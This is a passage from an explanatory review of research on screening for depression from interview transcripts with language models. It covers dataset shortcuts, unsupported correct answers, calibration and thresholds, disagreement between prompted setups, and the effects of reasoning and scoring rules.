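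Several teams had reported better results on DAIC-WOZ after adding Ellie's questions to the model's input, and they credited the extra context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper on the dataset of that name, suspected that the models were using a shortcut. They tested two kinds of model: Longformer, an encoder for long texts, and a graph network that links each word to the interviews containing it and gives every word its own probability of depression. They trained each kind on 107 interviews, once with only the participants' turns and once with only Ellie's, and scored the models on 35 other interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published F1 scores.

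| Model | Input | Macro-F1 | Correct (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 26 |
| Longformer | Interviewer | 0.84 | 30 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 30 |
| Graph network | Interviewer | 0.88 | 31 |
| Two graph networks, flagging only if both agree | One each | 0.90 | 32 |

The last row was the highest score anyone had published for this dataset using text alone, and Burdisso and colleagues got it by deliberately exploiting the bias. But the differences amount to few people, and the graph network's advantage from Ellie's turns is just one person.

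The parts of the interview that the models relied on provide better evidence. Longformer still scored 0.84 with only the second half of Ellie's turns, but 0.60 with only the first half. The participant version of the graph network used words from the whole conversation, while the interviewer version relied mostly on one stretch after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems. In one interview, the participant told Ellie about a diagnosis at the age of about ten and said that therapy had ended in the teenage years. The interviewer version classified this person using four of Ellie's questions, but not "have you been diagnosed with depression". Ellie can ask anyone that question, so the groups differ in the follow-ups she asks. Those follow-ups show that the person once had a diagnosis, but not that the person is depressed now.

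Watawana and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the comparison on three datasets and added results for held-out test sets. The table gives macro-F1.

| People scored | Model | Participant only | Interviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation (116) | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set (35) | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
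| E-DAIC, development set (56) | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set (47) | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, test set (56) | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The most striking result is on ANDROIDS, where Longformer reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words. It misclassified only two or three of the 116 Italian participants, even though the interviewers had been told to say very little. The graph network mostly used questions about family, work and the past week. Watawana and colleagues don't establish why those questions differed between the groups. The interviewers may have known who the patients were and spoken to them differently.

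Transcription errors may also have helped the prediction. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, the team produced the interviewer's text by extracting the audio between the participant's turns and running it through Whisper, a speech recogniser. Some of that audio is presumably silence or noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which the same version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech, often phrases typical of subtitles. One of the interviewer's turns in E-DAIC reads "Thanks for watching!" If depressed participants pause more, Whisper could add more invented text to the interviewer's side of their transcripts. In another excerpt, the transcript attributes the interviewer's question "why did you stop" to the participant. DAIC-WOZ has manual transcripts for both speakers, so its results don't have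 this problem.

The test-set results are weaker and mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, Longformer found 7 of the 14 depressed people from the participants' words and only 3 from Ellie's. On E-DAIC, the model scored higher with Ellie's words, but the participant-only score of 0.40 is about what flagging nobody would score, so that model was no help in identifying who was depressed among these 56 people. Watawana and colleagues chose each model's settings by its development score, which inflates the development results. Results also vary between studies. On the same 35 people, the interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.84 in a 2024 study and 0.73 in a 2026 one. DAIC-WOZ clearly contains a shortcut, but these results don't show how much of any other model's score depends on it.

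This risk mainly affects models trained on the dataset. Ishikawa and Duke point out that a prompted model has never seen the dataset's labels, so it can't have learned which questions go with them. It could still infer from "Do you still go to therapy?" that someone has been in therapy, but in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, prompted models given the interviewer's speech alone reached a median AUC of only 0.59.

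Researchers often remove the interviewer's turns to avoid the problem, but part of the shortcut remains. A participant who says "not since I was a teenager" is evidently answering a follow-up question, and a trained model can learn to recognise such replies. A safer solution is to ask every participant the same questions, but this only works for new interviews.

### Right answers without evidence

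A model can also be right about a symptom that nobody discussed. Suppose an interview never touches on sleep, and the participant reported no sleep problem on the questionnaire. The benchmark counts "no sleep disturbance" as correct, but the model could be giving that answer by default whenever sleep isn't mentioned. It would then be wrong for participants who have insomnia but don't mention it.

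Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, measured how often this happens. They took 271 participants from E-DAIC and 72 patients from PDCH, the Chinese consultations with Hamilton ratings, and considered eight symptoms for each person. That makes 2,744 pairs of a person and a symptom. Each pair gets one of four evidence states:

- **Absent:** the transcript contains no usable evidence about the symptom.
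- **Partial:** there are some signs, but too few to decide.
- **Conflicting:** usable statements point in both directions.
- **Sufficient:** there is enough evidence to decide that the person has the symptom, or that the person doesn't.

A statement is usable only if it concerns the participant, falls within the period the questionnaire covers and bears on the symptom in question, and if the participant doesn't take it back. Xu and colleagues illustrate the rules with four remarks about sleep:

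| Remark | Effect |
|---|---|
| "My mother can't sleep at all" | Excluded, because it concerns someone else |
| "I had terrible insomnia in college" | Excluded, because it was too long ago |
| "I haven't been sleeping well this week" | Counts as evidence of a sleep problem |
| "Well, actually I meant last month" | Cancels the previous remark |

After the third remark, the evidence for a sleep problem is sufficient. After the fourth, no usable evidence is left and the state is "absent", although a keyword search would still find many mentions of sleep. A clinician would ask how the person is sleeping now, but a model has only the transcript, so its output should leave the question open.

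By these rules, 42.6% of the pairs had no usable evidence and 40.2% had only partial evidence, so 82.8% lacked sufficient evidence. Evidence was sufficient for 74.1% of the PDCH pairs but only 1.9% of the E-DAIC pairs, or about 41 out of 2,168. Some such gap is to be expected, because a clinician who has to fill in the Hamilton scale works through the symptoms, while Ellie asks about only some of them and rarely about the last two weeks. The datasets also differ in language, questionnaire and preparation, so the interview format may not explain the whole gap. People whose transcripts had no usable evidence about a symptom still averaged 0.77 points on it, so missing evidence did not always mean that the symptom was absent.

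Xu and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-plus on 87 of the pairs, with four kinds of prompt. With the simplest prompt, each model got 52 answers right, but 42 or 43 of those lacked sufficient evidence. Most correct answers were still unsupported when the prompt required a quotation from the patient. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the models answered only 35% to 68% of the questions, and 69% to 78% of their correct answers were still unsupported. Across all models and prompts, the unsupported share of correct answers ranged from 69.2% to 96.9%.

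These percentages are alarming, but they depend heavily on the rules. One qualifying statement can establish that a symptom is present, but establishing its absence requires statements that cover every part of it. For example, someone who says "I fall asleep easily" might still wake at four in the morning. No pair in the collection met the standard for absence, so every correct answer of "no symptom" counts as unsupported.

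Only 468 pairs had sufficient evidence, always for the presence of the symptom, and in 100 of these the clinical or questionnaire label marks the symptom as absent. The evidence therefore agrees with only 368 of the 2,744 labels, or 13%. A program that reproduced every label perfectly would have the other 87% of its correct answers counted as unsupported. The models' rates of 69% to 97% fall on either side of that figure, so they reflect the transcripts more than the models. Xu and colleagues make a similar point, and they don't claim to know how the models reached their answers. The strict rule for absence isn't the only cause, because 76.0% of the pairs labelled as having the symptom also lacked sufficient evidence.

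The evidence states came mostly from other language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.8-max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the pairs, and a statistical model combined their judgements. There were fewer than two valid judgements per pair on average. The team also edited transcripts in ways that should have either changed the state or left it alone, such as inserting a denial or a remark about someone else. On these edited transcripts, the models individually gave the expected state in only 4% to 28% of cases, compared with 80% to 92% for people.

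A check by human annotators still supports the main result. Two people labelled 120 pairs without seeing the models' judgements, and a third settled their disagreements. The resulting labels matched the combined model judgements 76.5% of the time. On average, 79.1% of the tested models' correct answers were unsupported according to the human labels, compared with 81.8% according to the combined model judgements.

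The figure for E-DAIC is less reliable because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reformatted those transcripts, and nobody independently checked that it had preserved their meaning. The time rule could also have a large effect, because people seldom say in conversation when their symptoms occurred. When Xu and colleagues compared 29 pairs with an older set of human annotations, agreement ranged from 27.6% to 79.3%, depending on how they interpreted that rule. The model test used only 87 pairs, lightweight models and one run of each prompt, so its results can't show how the models rank or how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

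Screening systems should record "not discussed" separately from "denied". The prompt in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* treats the two alike. *EDA* (2026) describes a system that separates them. Its first step collects a quotation for each PHQ-9 symptom the participant reports, lists explicit denials separately and leaves items blank if the text doesn't support them. A clinician could then ask about the blank items.

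### Symptoms weighed against protective circumstances

Models also make mistakes when the evidence is in the text. Given the invented sentence "I cry most evenings, but my sister comes round a lot and I haven't missed a day of work", a model may treat the second half as a reason to answer "not depressed". Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, looked for this pattern in 555 interviews about stressful experiences, coping and support, which seem to come from the same collection as those in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*. Structured diagnostic interviews had found depression in 81 of the participants.

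Five models each wrote a two- or three-sentence rationale and then answered yes or no. Accuracy for depression ranged from 77% for GPT-4o Mini to 86% for GPT-4.1 Mini, barely better than flagging nobody. Zhu and colleagues then counted three kinds of words in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales. The table's first two columns of numbers are average counts for the depressed people the model found and those it missed. The last two are regression coefficients, which are positive if more of these words go with a positive answer or diagnosis.

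| Words in the rationale | Found | Missed | Link with the model's "yes" | Link with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 3.35 | 3.69 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| Impaired functioning | 0.57 | 0.16 | +0.69 | +0.32 |
| Coping, support, good functioning | 0.78 | 1.33 | −0.78 | −0.48 |

The model's rationales contained about as many mentions of symptoms for the people it missed as for those it found. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often detected the symptoms but gave them less weight when the person was also coping, had support or functioned well. Their evidence is clearest for anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. For depression, only the difference in impairment words was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the difference in protective words could be due to chance.

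It is reasonable for the model to give some weight to protective circumstances, because a diagnosis of depression requires real distress or impairment. Protective words in the model's rationale were also associated with the absence of a diagnosis (coefficient −0.48). Their association with the model's answer was stronger (−0.78), but that doesn't prove the model gave these circumstances too much weight. The model wrote both the rationale and the answer, so the two should agree more closely with each other than with a clinician's diagnosis.

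Counting words in rationales is also a crude method. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one rationale includes the phrase "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness". All three terms are on the list of symptom words, so they would count as evidence of symptoms unless the program skipped negated words, which Zhu and colleagues don't mention. That could explain why symptom words were associated with a "no" answer. The list of protective words includes "therapy" and "counseling", so being in treatment counts as a good sign, whereas models trained on DAIC-WOZ used questions about therapy as a sign of depression. A direct test would add a mention of a supportive sister to an otherwise unchanged transcript and check whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues didn't run such a test, and they acknowledge that a rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

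### Direct talk of symptoms as legitimate evidence

Much of the signal in interviews comes from people talking about their symptoms, and a trained text model's scores rise sharply on passages full of such talk. Ishikawa and Duke, who measured this, argue that such a signal isn't necessarily invalid, because what a person says about mood, sleep or appetite is clinically meaningful. This is a good reply to the complaint that a model merely picks up the obvious, since a screening tool doesn't need to find hidden markers of depression in talk about unrelated topics. A clinician would also use a participant's statement that she can't get out of bed and no longer enjoys anything.

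Models also don't depend entirely on people naming their illness. In *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025), 27% of the depressed samples contained no form of the word "depression". *MATCHA* (2026), a study of Chinese social media posts on several disorders, hid the names of the disorders from its classifiers. The largest drop in score was only 0.043, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and hiding other clinical terms made little further difference. However, its labels come from membership of online communities, so the classifiers may have relied on other habits of those communities.

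The reply doesn't cover shortcuts, such as using Ellie's follow-up questions, or lucky guesses, such as assuming that an unmentioned symptom is absent. In both cases, the model isn't relying on anything the participant said about that symptom. The reply also doesn't justify comparing a score from a symptom interview with one from ordinary conversation. The study of "mirror" evaluations compared these two kinds of text using 110 people recruited at a university. Each person first gave a life history, covering work, relationships, health and plans, and then answered ten questions about the DSM criteria for depression. The researchers prompted three models with each transcript separately. The table shows how the models' estimates correlated with the interviewer's symptom count and with participants' self-reported PHQ-9 scores.

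| Model | Symptom count, from symptom interview | Symptom count, from life history | PHQ-9, from symptom interview | PHQ-9, from life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The correlations of about 0.90 show only that the models and the interviewer scored the same answers similarly. The PHQ-9 was independent of both interviews, and the models did not consistently match it better using the symptom interview than using the life history. The trained interviewer asked about every symptom, but the resulting count correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's scores from the life history.

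With 110 people, each of these lower correlations could be off by about 0.13 in either direction. The life history also included questions about sleep, eating and mental health, so it contained some talk of symptoms. However, leaving the sleep item out of the calculation lowered the correlation by only about 0.04.

The models were much worse at identifying individual symptoms from the life histories. GPT-4 Turbo found 40% of the symptoms the interviewer had recorded, and only 37% of those it reported were correct. Its totals still ranked people fairly well, perhaps because they reflected how distressed each person was overall. A clinic might use such a total to decide whom to assess first, but it shouldn't put the model's list of symptoms in a patient's record.

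## Thresholds, calibration and disagreement between models

A model can rank people well and still flag far too many or too few of them. Adding five points to everyone's score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a clinic that flags totals of 10 or more would flag many more people. Calibration is the agreement between a model's scores and observed results. If a model's totals are well calibrated, the people it scores at 12 average about 12 on the questionnaire. If its probabilities are well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 people given a probability of 0.3 are depressed. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.04, meaning that the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by four percentage points on average.

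### Nearly equal AUC, different decisions

In the most detailed study of this problem, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (October 2026), Baihan Lin tested prompted open models on the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Two of them, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. The table shows their decisions at a threshold total score of 10, per 100 people of whom 30 are depressed according to the PHQ-8. The last five rows are calculated from Lin's figures for people flagged and missed.

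| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Depressed people missed (of 30) | 14 | 1 |
| Depressed people found | 16 | 29 |
| False positives (of 70) | 8 | 51 |
| Sensitivity | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 48% |

At least 56 of the 100 people would get a different result if the clinic switched from Qwen to Mistral. Qwen misses almost half of the depressed people, while Mistral flags most of the healthy ones.

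Lin chose this pair because, among models with nearly equal AUCs, these two differed most in how many people they flagged. The table shows each model with the prompt and scoring method that gave its median AUC, which for Qwen was an unusually strict combination. Across all 80 combinations Lin tried with Qwen, the share of people flagged ranged from 17% to 98%, with a median of 67%. The table therefore compares two setups more than two models, and rewording Qwen's prompt could produce a similar gap.

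### 880 ways to rate the same interview

A setup in Lin's study is one combination of these choices:

- one of 11 open models, with 1.2 to 21 billion parameters
- the participant's words alone, or the whole conversation
- one of five instructions: fill in the questionnaire for the participant, rate as an experienced psychiatrist, count only symptoms the participant reports, answer as the participant would, or use every cue, including tone
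- eight symptom ratings, given as digits or as letters in either order, or one overall total
- the most probable answer, or an average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities

As an example of the last choice, suppose a model gives the ratings 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The most probable rating is 2 and the weighted average is 1.9. Lin applied all 880 combinations of these choices to every interview.

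AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.88 across the 880 setups, and 540 of them reached at least 0.70. Two setups drawn at random from those 540 gave opposite decisions for 40% of participants on average. No participant got the same decision from all 880 setups. Exactly half of the 880 flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 total was 5, well below the cutoff.

The 40% figure depends on which setups count as reasonable. Some of Lin's setups are odd choices for a clinic, such as asking a model with about one billion parameters to role-play the patient. Disagreement was 31% among 44 setups that were more conventional, using the questionnaire's or the psychiatrist's instruction, digit answers and weighted averages. It was 12% among the 75 setups whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, but a clinic would need labelled data to identify those.

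Lin also measured how much of the variation in scores came from the people and how much from the setups. An invented example with two people and two models shows what such a calculation means:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Person B | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Average | 6 | 14 | 10 |

The people's averages are 2 points from the overall average of 10, and the models' averages are 4 points from it. Squaring these distances gives variances of 4 and 16, so the choice of model accounts for 80% of the variation in scores and the person for 20%. Both models rank B above A, but at a threshold of 10, Model 1 flags nobody and Model 2 flags both.

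In the 330 setups that summed weighted symptom ratings, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% came from the answer format affecting models differently, and 8.1% from models differing in how they scored participants relative to one another. These shares would change with another selection of models, and Lin's selection includes some very weak models. Still, the model's share remained 1.9 to 6.3 times the participants' share when Lin left out each developer's models in turn.

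The share of people a setup flagged depended almost entirely on how far it over-rated PHQ-8 totals on average. A curve based on this average explained 91% of the variation. Near the middle of the curve, each extra point of over-rating added 13 flagged people per 100. Lin acknowledges that the relationship is partly built in, because both quantities come from the same scores.

### Small changes with large effects

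In one comparison, Lin kept the interview and symptom descriptions the same but reversed the order of the answer options. A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day" in one version, and the opposite in the other. The share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points, and by 85 for one model. A likely reason is that some models favour certain letters regardless of the question. A model that always answered A would rate everyone as healthy in the first version and as severely depressed in the second.

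The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time. The middle column gives the median share of participants whose result changed at a threshold of 10. For the last column, both setups had to flag the same number of people.

| Change | Different result at 10 | Different result with equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Use letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
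| Ask for a psychiatrist's rating | 7% | 8% |
| Rate unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Ask for one total instead of eight ratings | 24% | 15% |
| Include the interviewer's words | 11% | 17% |
| Use a different model | 35% | 25% |

Digit answers are a safer choice than letters. For summed symptom ratings, digits had a median AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for letters in the usual order and 0.66 for reversed letters. When Lin compressed Qwen2.5 7B to four bits per weight and ran it with a different program, a median of 21% of decisions changed. Because Lin made both changes together, the result doesn't show which was responsible.

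### How many people, and which people

Two setups can disagree because they flag different numbers of people, or because they choose different people. A short formula separates the two:

disagreement = difference in shares flagged + 2 × the smaller one-sided disagreement

Suppose setup A flags 30 of 100 people and setup B flags 50, including 27 of the people A flags. Then 3 people are flagged only by A and 23 only by B, so the setups disagree about 26 people. Of these disagreements, 20 arise because B flags 20 more people than A. The other 6 arise because B flags 3 other people in place of the 3 that only A flags.

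Among Lin's 540 setups with an AUC of at least 0.70, differences in the share of people flagged accounted for about 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. Lenient setups flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus additional people.

Much of the disagreement remains even with better thresholds. Lin had each setup flag its 57 highest-scoring participants, the same number as scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Two setups with good AUCs still disagreed on 18% of participants, or roughly 34 people, so each list had about 17 names missing from the other. Lists drawn at random would disagree on 42%. When Lin used one standard setup for each model, without selecting by AUC, the disagreement was 25%.

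When each setup flagged the same number of people, most of the disagreement was about people with at least mild symptoms. Two setups disagreed about 27% of participants with PHQ-8 totals from 10 to 14, but only 9% of those with totals of 4 or less. At the fixed threshold of 10, people with few or no symptoms accounted for almost half of all disagreement, because lenient setups flagged so many of them.

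The models may also respond to things other than depression. More setups flagged participants who talked a lot than quieter participants with the same PHQ-8 total. Among people below the cutoff, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were also flagged more often than their PHQ-8 totals predicted. PHQ-8 and post-traumatic stress scores correlated so closely in this sample (0.84) that the data can't show whether the models distinguish the two conditions.

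### Recalibrating with 40 labelled people

A clinic can correct a model's threshold with a small number of local labels. In Lin's main method, the steps are:

1. Forty people give an interview and fill in the PHQ-8. Suppose 12 of them score 10 or more.
2. The researcher runs each setup on the 40 interviews and discards it if its AUC is below 0.70.
3. For each remaining setup, the researcher sorts the 40 people by model score and places the threshold so that it flags 12, or as close to 12 as tied scores allow. For a setup that over-rates people, the new threshold might be 15 instead of 10.
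4. The setup uses its new threshold for everyone else.

Lin repeated this with 200 random choices of 40 participants, each time testing on the other 149. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. Lin also tried other rules for using the 40 labels. In the table, accuracy is an average over setups, while sensitivity and specificity are medians.

| Rule | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
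|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Match the share of positive PHQ-8 results | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Subtract the average over-rating | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Flag at least 80% of the labelled positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

An accuracy of 75% is only five points better than flagging nobody, because 70% of these participants scored below 10. The gain came largely from fewer false positives, and the typical setup missed more depressed people than before. A clinic that wants to find most cases might prefer the last rule, even though it is slightly less accurate than flagging nobody.

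The remaining disagreement, about one person in five, is close to what Lin found with lists of equal length. Moving a threshold doesn't change the order in which a model ranks people, so two models with different rankings will still choose different people. More labels hardly reduced the disagreement, which was 22% with 20 labelled people and 20% with 80.

A majority vote of the recalibrated setups raised accuracy to 78%. If a clinic acted only when at least 80% of the setups agreed, it would decide 71% of cases, with 86% accuracy. DepressLLM's accuracy similarly rose when only its confident predictions were counted. But the setups reached 80% agreement less often for depressed people, on average for 24 of the 45 in the test group, compared with 82 of the 104 others. Labelling all 106 of these people as not depressed would be correct for 77% of them, and the majority vote still missed 44%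 of the depressed people among them.

Lin repeated the whole study on 86 E-DAIC interviews conducted by an automatic interviewer. Setups with good AUCs again disagreed on 40% of participants, and calibrating with new labels from that group reduced this to 21%. Reusing the DAIC-WOZ calibration was riskier. Subtracting the over-rating measured on DAIC-WOZ reduced the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who had positive PHQ-8 results. Thresholds that matched the share of positives on DAIC-WOZ did better, flagging 37%. The usual default cutoff of 0.5 can also be far off. Ishikawa and Duke found that the best cutoff for a prompted model's probability on E-DAIC was 0.15.

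These recalibration results are exploratory, because Lin added the analyses after seeing the main results for both groups. Lin had originally planned to use isotonic regression, which converts model scores into estimated PHQ-8 totals and never gives a higher score a lower estimate. If four people with model scores of 6, 9, 12 and 15 have true totals of 3, 7, 5 and 14, the middle two totals are out of order. The method replaces both with their average, so the estimates are 3, 6, 6 and 14. With 40 labels, this reduced the gap between the strictest and most lenient setups from 100 percentage points to 58, short of the halving Lin had predicted.

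### Calibration after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on questionnaire totals should help calibration, since the model learns from the scale it has to reproduce, but its scores can still be inaccurate at some severity levels. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 27B to predict PHQ-9 totals from users' first week of conversation with Ash, a mental health app made by their employer. On 422 new users, the model had an AUC of 0.88, but it scored people too close to the average. Of the 29 users with minimal symptoms, it placed only one in the right severity band and put ten in the moderate band or higher. It recognised 51 of the 127 severe cases.

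Models trained to minimise squared errors often predict totals near the training average when the text leaves the total uncertain, because this avoids very large errors. In this study the average was about 16, and 82% of the users scored 10 or more. At the cutoff of 10, sensitivity was 0.92 and specificity 0.64. Tieleman and colleagues point out that a higher threshold would balance the two without retraining. It would not correct the predicted totals, and a clinic would need accurate totals to tell mild depression from severe.

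Chlasta and Struzik (2026), in *HiPAD*, describe the opposite problem, in which fine-tuning spread the predictions too widely. Their system combines recordings of how people walk with interview transcripts and a short description of each person's personality, age and circumstances. To encode the description, they compared RoBERTa-large, a general encoder, with a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model. In the older of two age groups, the fine-tuned model raised agreement on the yes-or-no label from a kappa of 0.646 to 0.776, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement with the PHQ-9 totals fell from 0.549 to 0.415 on a similar scale. Its predicted totals ranged from 0.67 to 9.78, compared with 2.0 to 5.0 for RoBERTa-large.

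Chlasta and Struzik conclude that fine-tuned models need recalibration, either by isotonic regression or by Platt scaling, which is logistic regression with the model's score as its only input. Platt scaling fits only one weight and a constant, so it can work with fewer labels than isotonic regression, but it can correct only errors that a logistic curve can describe.

Their advice is sensible, but their results are weak evidence for it. They blame the fall in severity-grading performance on fixed thresholds applied to extreme totals, but by their own description they used those thresholds only for the younger group, and the reported fall is in the older one. A wider range of predicted totals isn't necessarily worse, because some participants had true totals of 10 or more, which RoBERTa-large never came close to predicting. In the younger group, fine-tuning also lowered agreement on the yes-or-no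 label, from 0.636 to 0.564. Each group had only 22 or 23 test participants, so a few people could account for any of these changes.

### Repeated runs and transcription errors

Lin read each answer directly from the model's probabilities, so the results contain almost no random variation. A model that writes its answer in the usual way can give the same person a different score on each run. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran three models three times each on speech from 111 people in Scotland, who had talked for one or two minutes about life during the COVID-19 lockdown. The labels came from the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a self-report questionnaire that scores anxiety and depression separately from 0 to 21.

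The team measured agreement between runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated scores match apart from a constant shift. They used human transcripts and three automatic versions, in which 9% to 10% of words were wrong. Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B stayed at about 0.89 or higher in every condition. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement on depression fell from 0.82 with human transcripts to 0.38 with the least accurate automatic version. Llama 3.1 8B was also among the best models in Lin's study, with a median AUC of 0.84, so a model can rank cases well by its output probabilities and still give unstable written answers.

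Consistent scores can be inaccurate. Gemma gave the most consistent scores of the three models, but with human transcripts its depression scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with the questionnaire, compared with 0.56 for Phi-4. Lin similarly found that, within single ratings, most setups scored the eight symptoms in a consistent pattern, but this consistency was unrelated to AUC across setups. A model can base all eight symptom scores on one overall assessment of a person, whether or not that assessment is right.

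Transcription errors even helped in one case. The speech recogniser often left out hesitations such as "erm", which Phi-4 tended to treat as signs of anxiety. Without them, the correlation between Phi-4's anxiety scores and the questionnaire rose from 0.47 to 0.50. The increase is small enough to be chance, but the keywords Phi-4 cited are consistent with this explanation.

The models agreed much less on reasons than on scores. Loweimi and colleagues asked each model for the words in the transcript that had influenced its rating. For depression, the average overlap between two models' lists ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of five keywords with one in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. Yet the depression scores of Phi-4 and Gemma had a correlation of 0.84 with human transcripts as input. A clinician who sees one model's keywords shouldn't assume that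 they explain the score.

### Larger models, reasoning and written scoring rules

Lin's results may not apply to the strongest current models. The dataset's licence required local processing, which limited the study to open models of up to 21 billion parameters. None of them wrote out reasoning before answering. Larger models ranked people better and varied less, but even for Qwen2.5 14B, which had the highest median AUC, the share of people flagged ranged from 1% to 82% depending on the setup. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so it is unknown whether psychiatrists would have agreed more often than the models did.

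Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, tested newer models with and without reasoning on two sets of Reddit posts labelled by severity. When asked for a label directly, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B rated 47% to 77% of posts above the reference label. Written reasoning reduced this share for Claude and DeepSeek to 18–24% on the DepSeverity dataset and to 54% on the other. It hardly helped the much smaller Qwen model on DepSeverity and made its over-rating worse on the other.

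Reasoning also made DeepSeek miss more of the 56 severe posts in DepSeverity, 42 compared with 16 when it answered directly. Reasoning still raised its overall agreement with the labels from 0.219 to 0.504 on a kappa scale that penalises large errors more heavily. Using 600 labelled posts to recalibrate the direct answers raised agreement only to 0.330, so reasoning did more than shift the threshold. However, the labels are doubtful, because all the DepSeverity posts came from a dataset about stress, and Chen, applying clinical criteria without seeing the labels, found no depressive content in 13 of 25 posts marked severe.

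The study also shows how thresholds can distort a comparison of methods. Chen had each model mark which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms appeared in a post, and a program turned the count into a severity label. On DepSeverity, this method scored higher than free reasoning for all three models when Chen fitted the thresholds to 600 labelled posts, but lower for all three when the thresholds were fixed in advance. Comparing the fitted version with an ordinary prompt would have credited the method with a gain that came from the labels. Counting symptoms gave more stable results, with 21 and 29 of 706 labels changing between two identical runs for the two larger models, compared with 105 and 132 when they reasoned freely.

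Clear scoring instructions may reduce a model's need for explicit reasoning. *LLAMADRS*, which used recorded clinical interviews, found that explicit reasoning helped when the prompt gave little structure but helped little when the prompt included clinical descriptions of the symptoms.

*ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results with larger models. The team used 204 clinical interviews, 121 with patients of eating disorder services and 83 from a depression study. They prompted the model separately for each Hamilton symptom, asking it to find the relevant passages, justify a rating and then give a score. They left out slowed movement and agitation, which a clinician has to see. In a second version, they added scoring conventions from expert notes, such as not counting insomnia with a clear external cause.

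The table compares the totals with the clinicians' ratings. A constant difference between model and clinician lowers absolute agreement but does not affect correlation.

| Model | Correlation, standard | Correlation, with conventions | Absolute agreement, standard | Absolute agreement, with conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS | 0.811 | 0.854 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Llama Scout 4 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.743 | 0.810 |
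| DeepSeek R1 | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.781 | 0.741 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.852 | 0.856 | 0.755 | 0.724 |

Vail and colleagues argue that written conventions can calibrate a model without further training. All five models came fairly close to the clinicians, and the conventions improved every correlation. But they reduced absolute agreement for Gemini and Claude and improved it only for GPT OSS and Llama, so the results support the claim for just those two. The paper's abstract gives an absolute agreement of 0.877 with the conventions, but in the detailed results that number is DeepSeek R1's correlation.

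A single correction wouldn't have worked for both groups, because Gemini's average error with the standard prompts was 2.2 points in the eating disorder group and 4.9 in the depression study. The task was easier than Lin's because the clinicians' ratings came from the same interviews.

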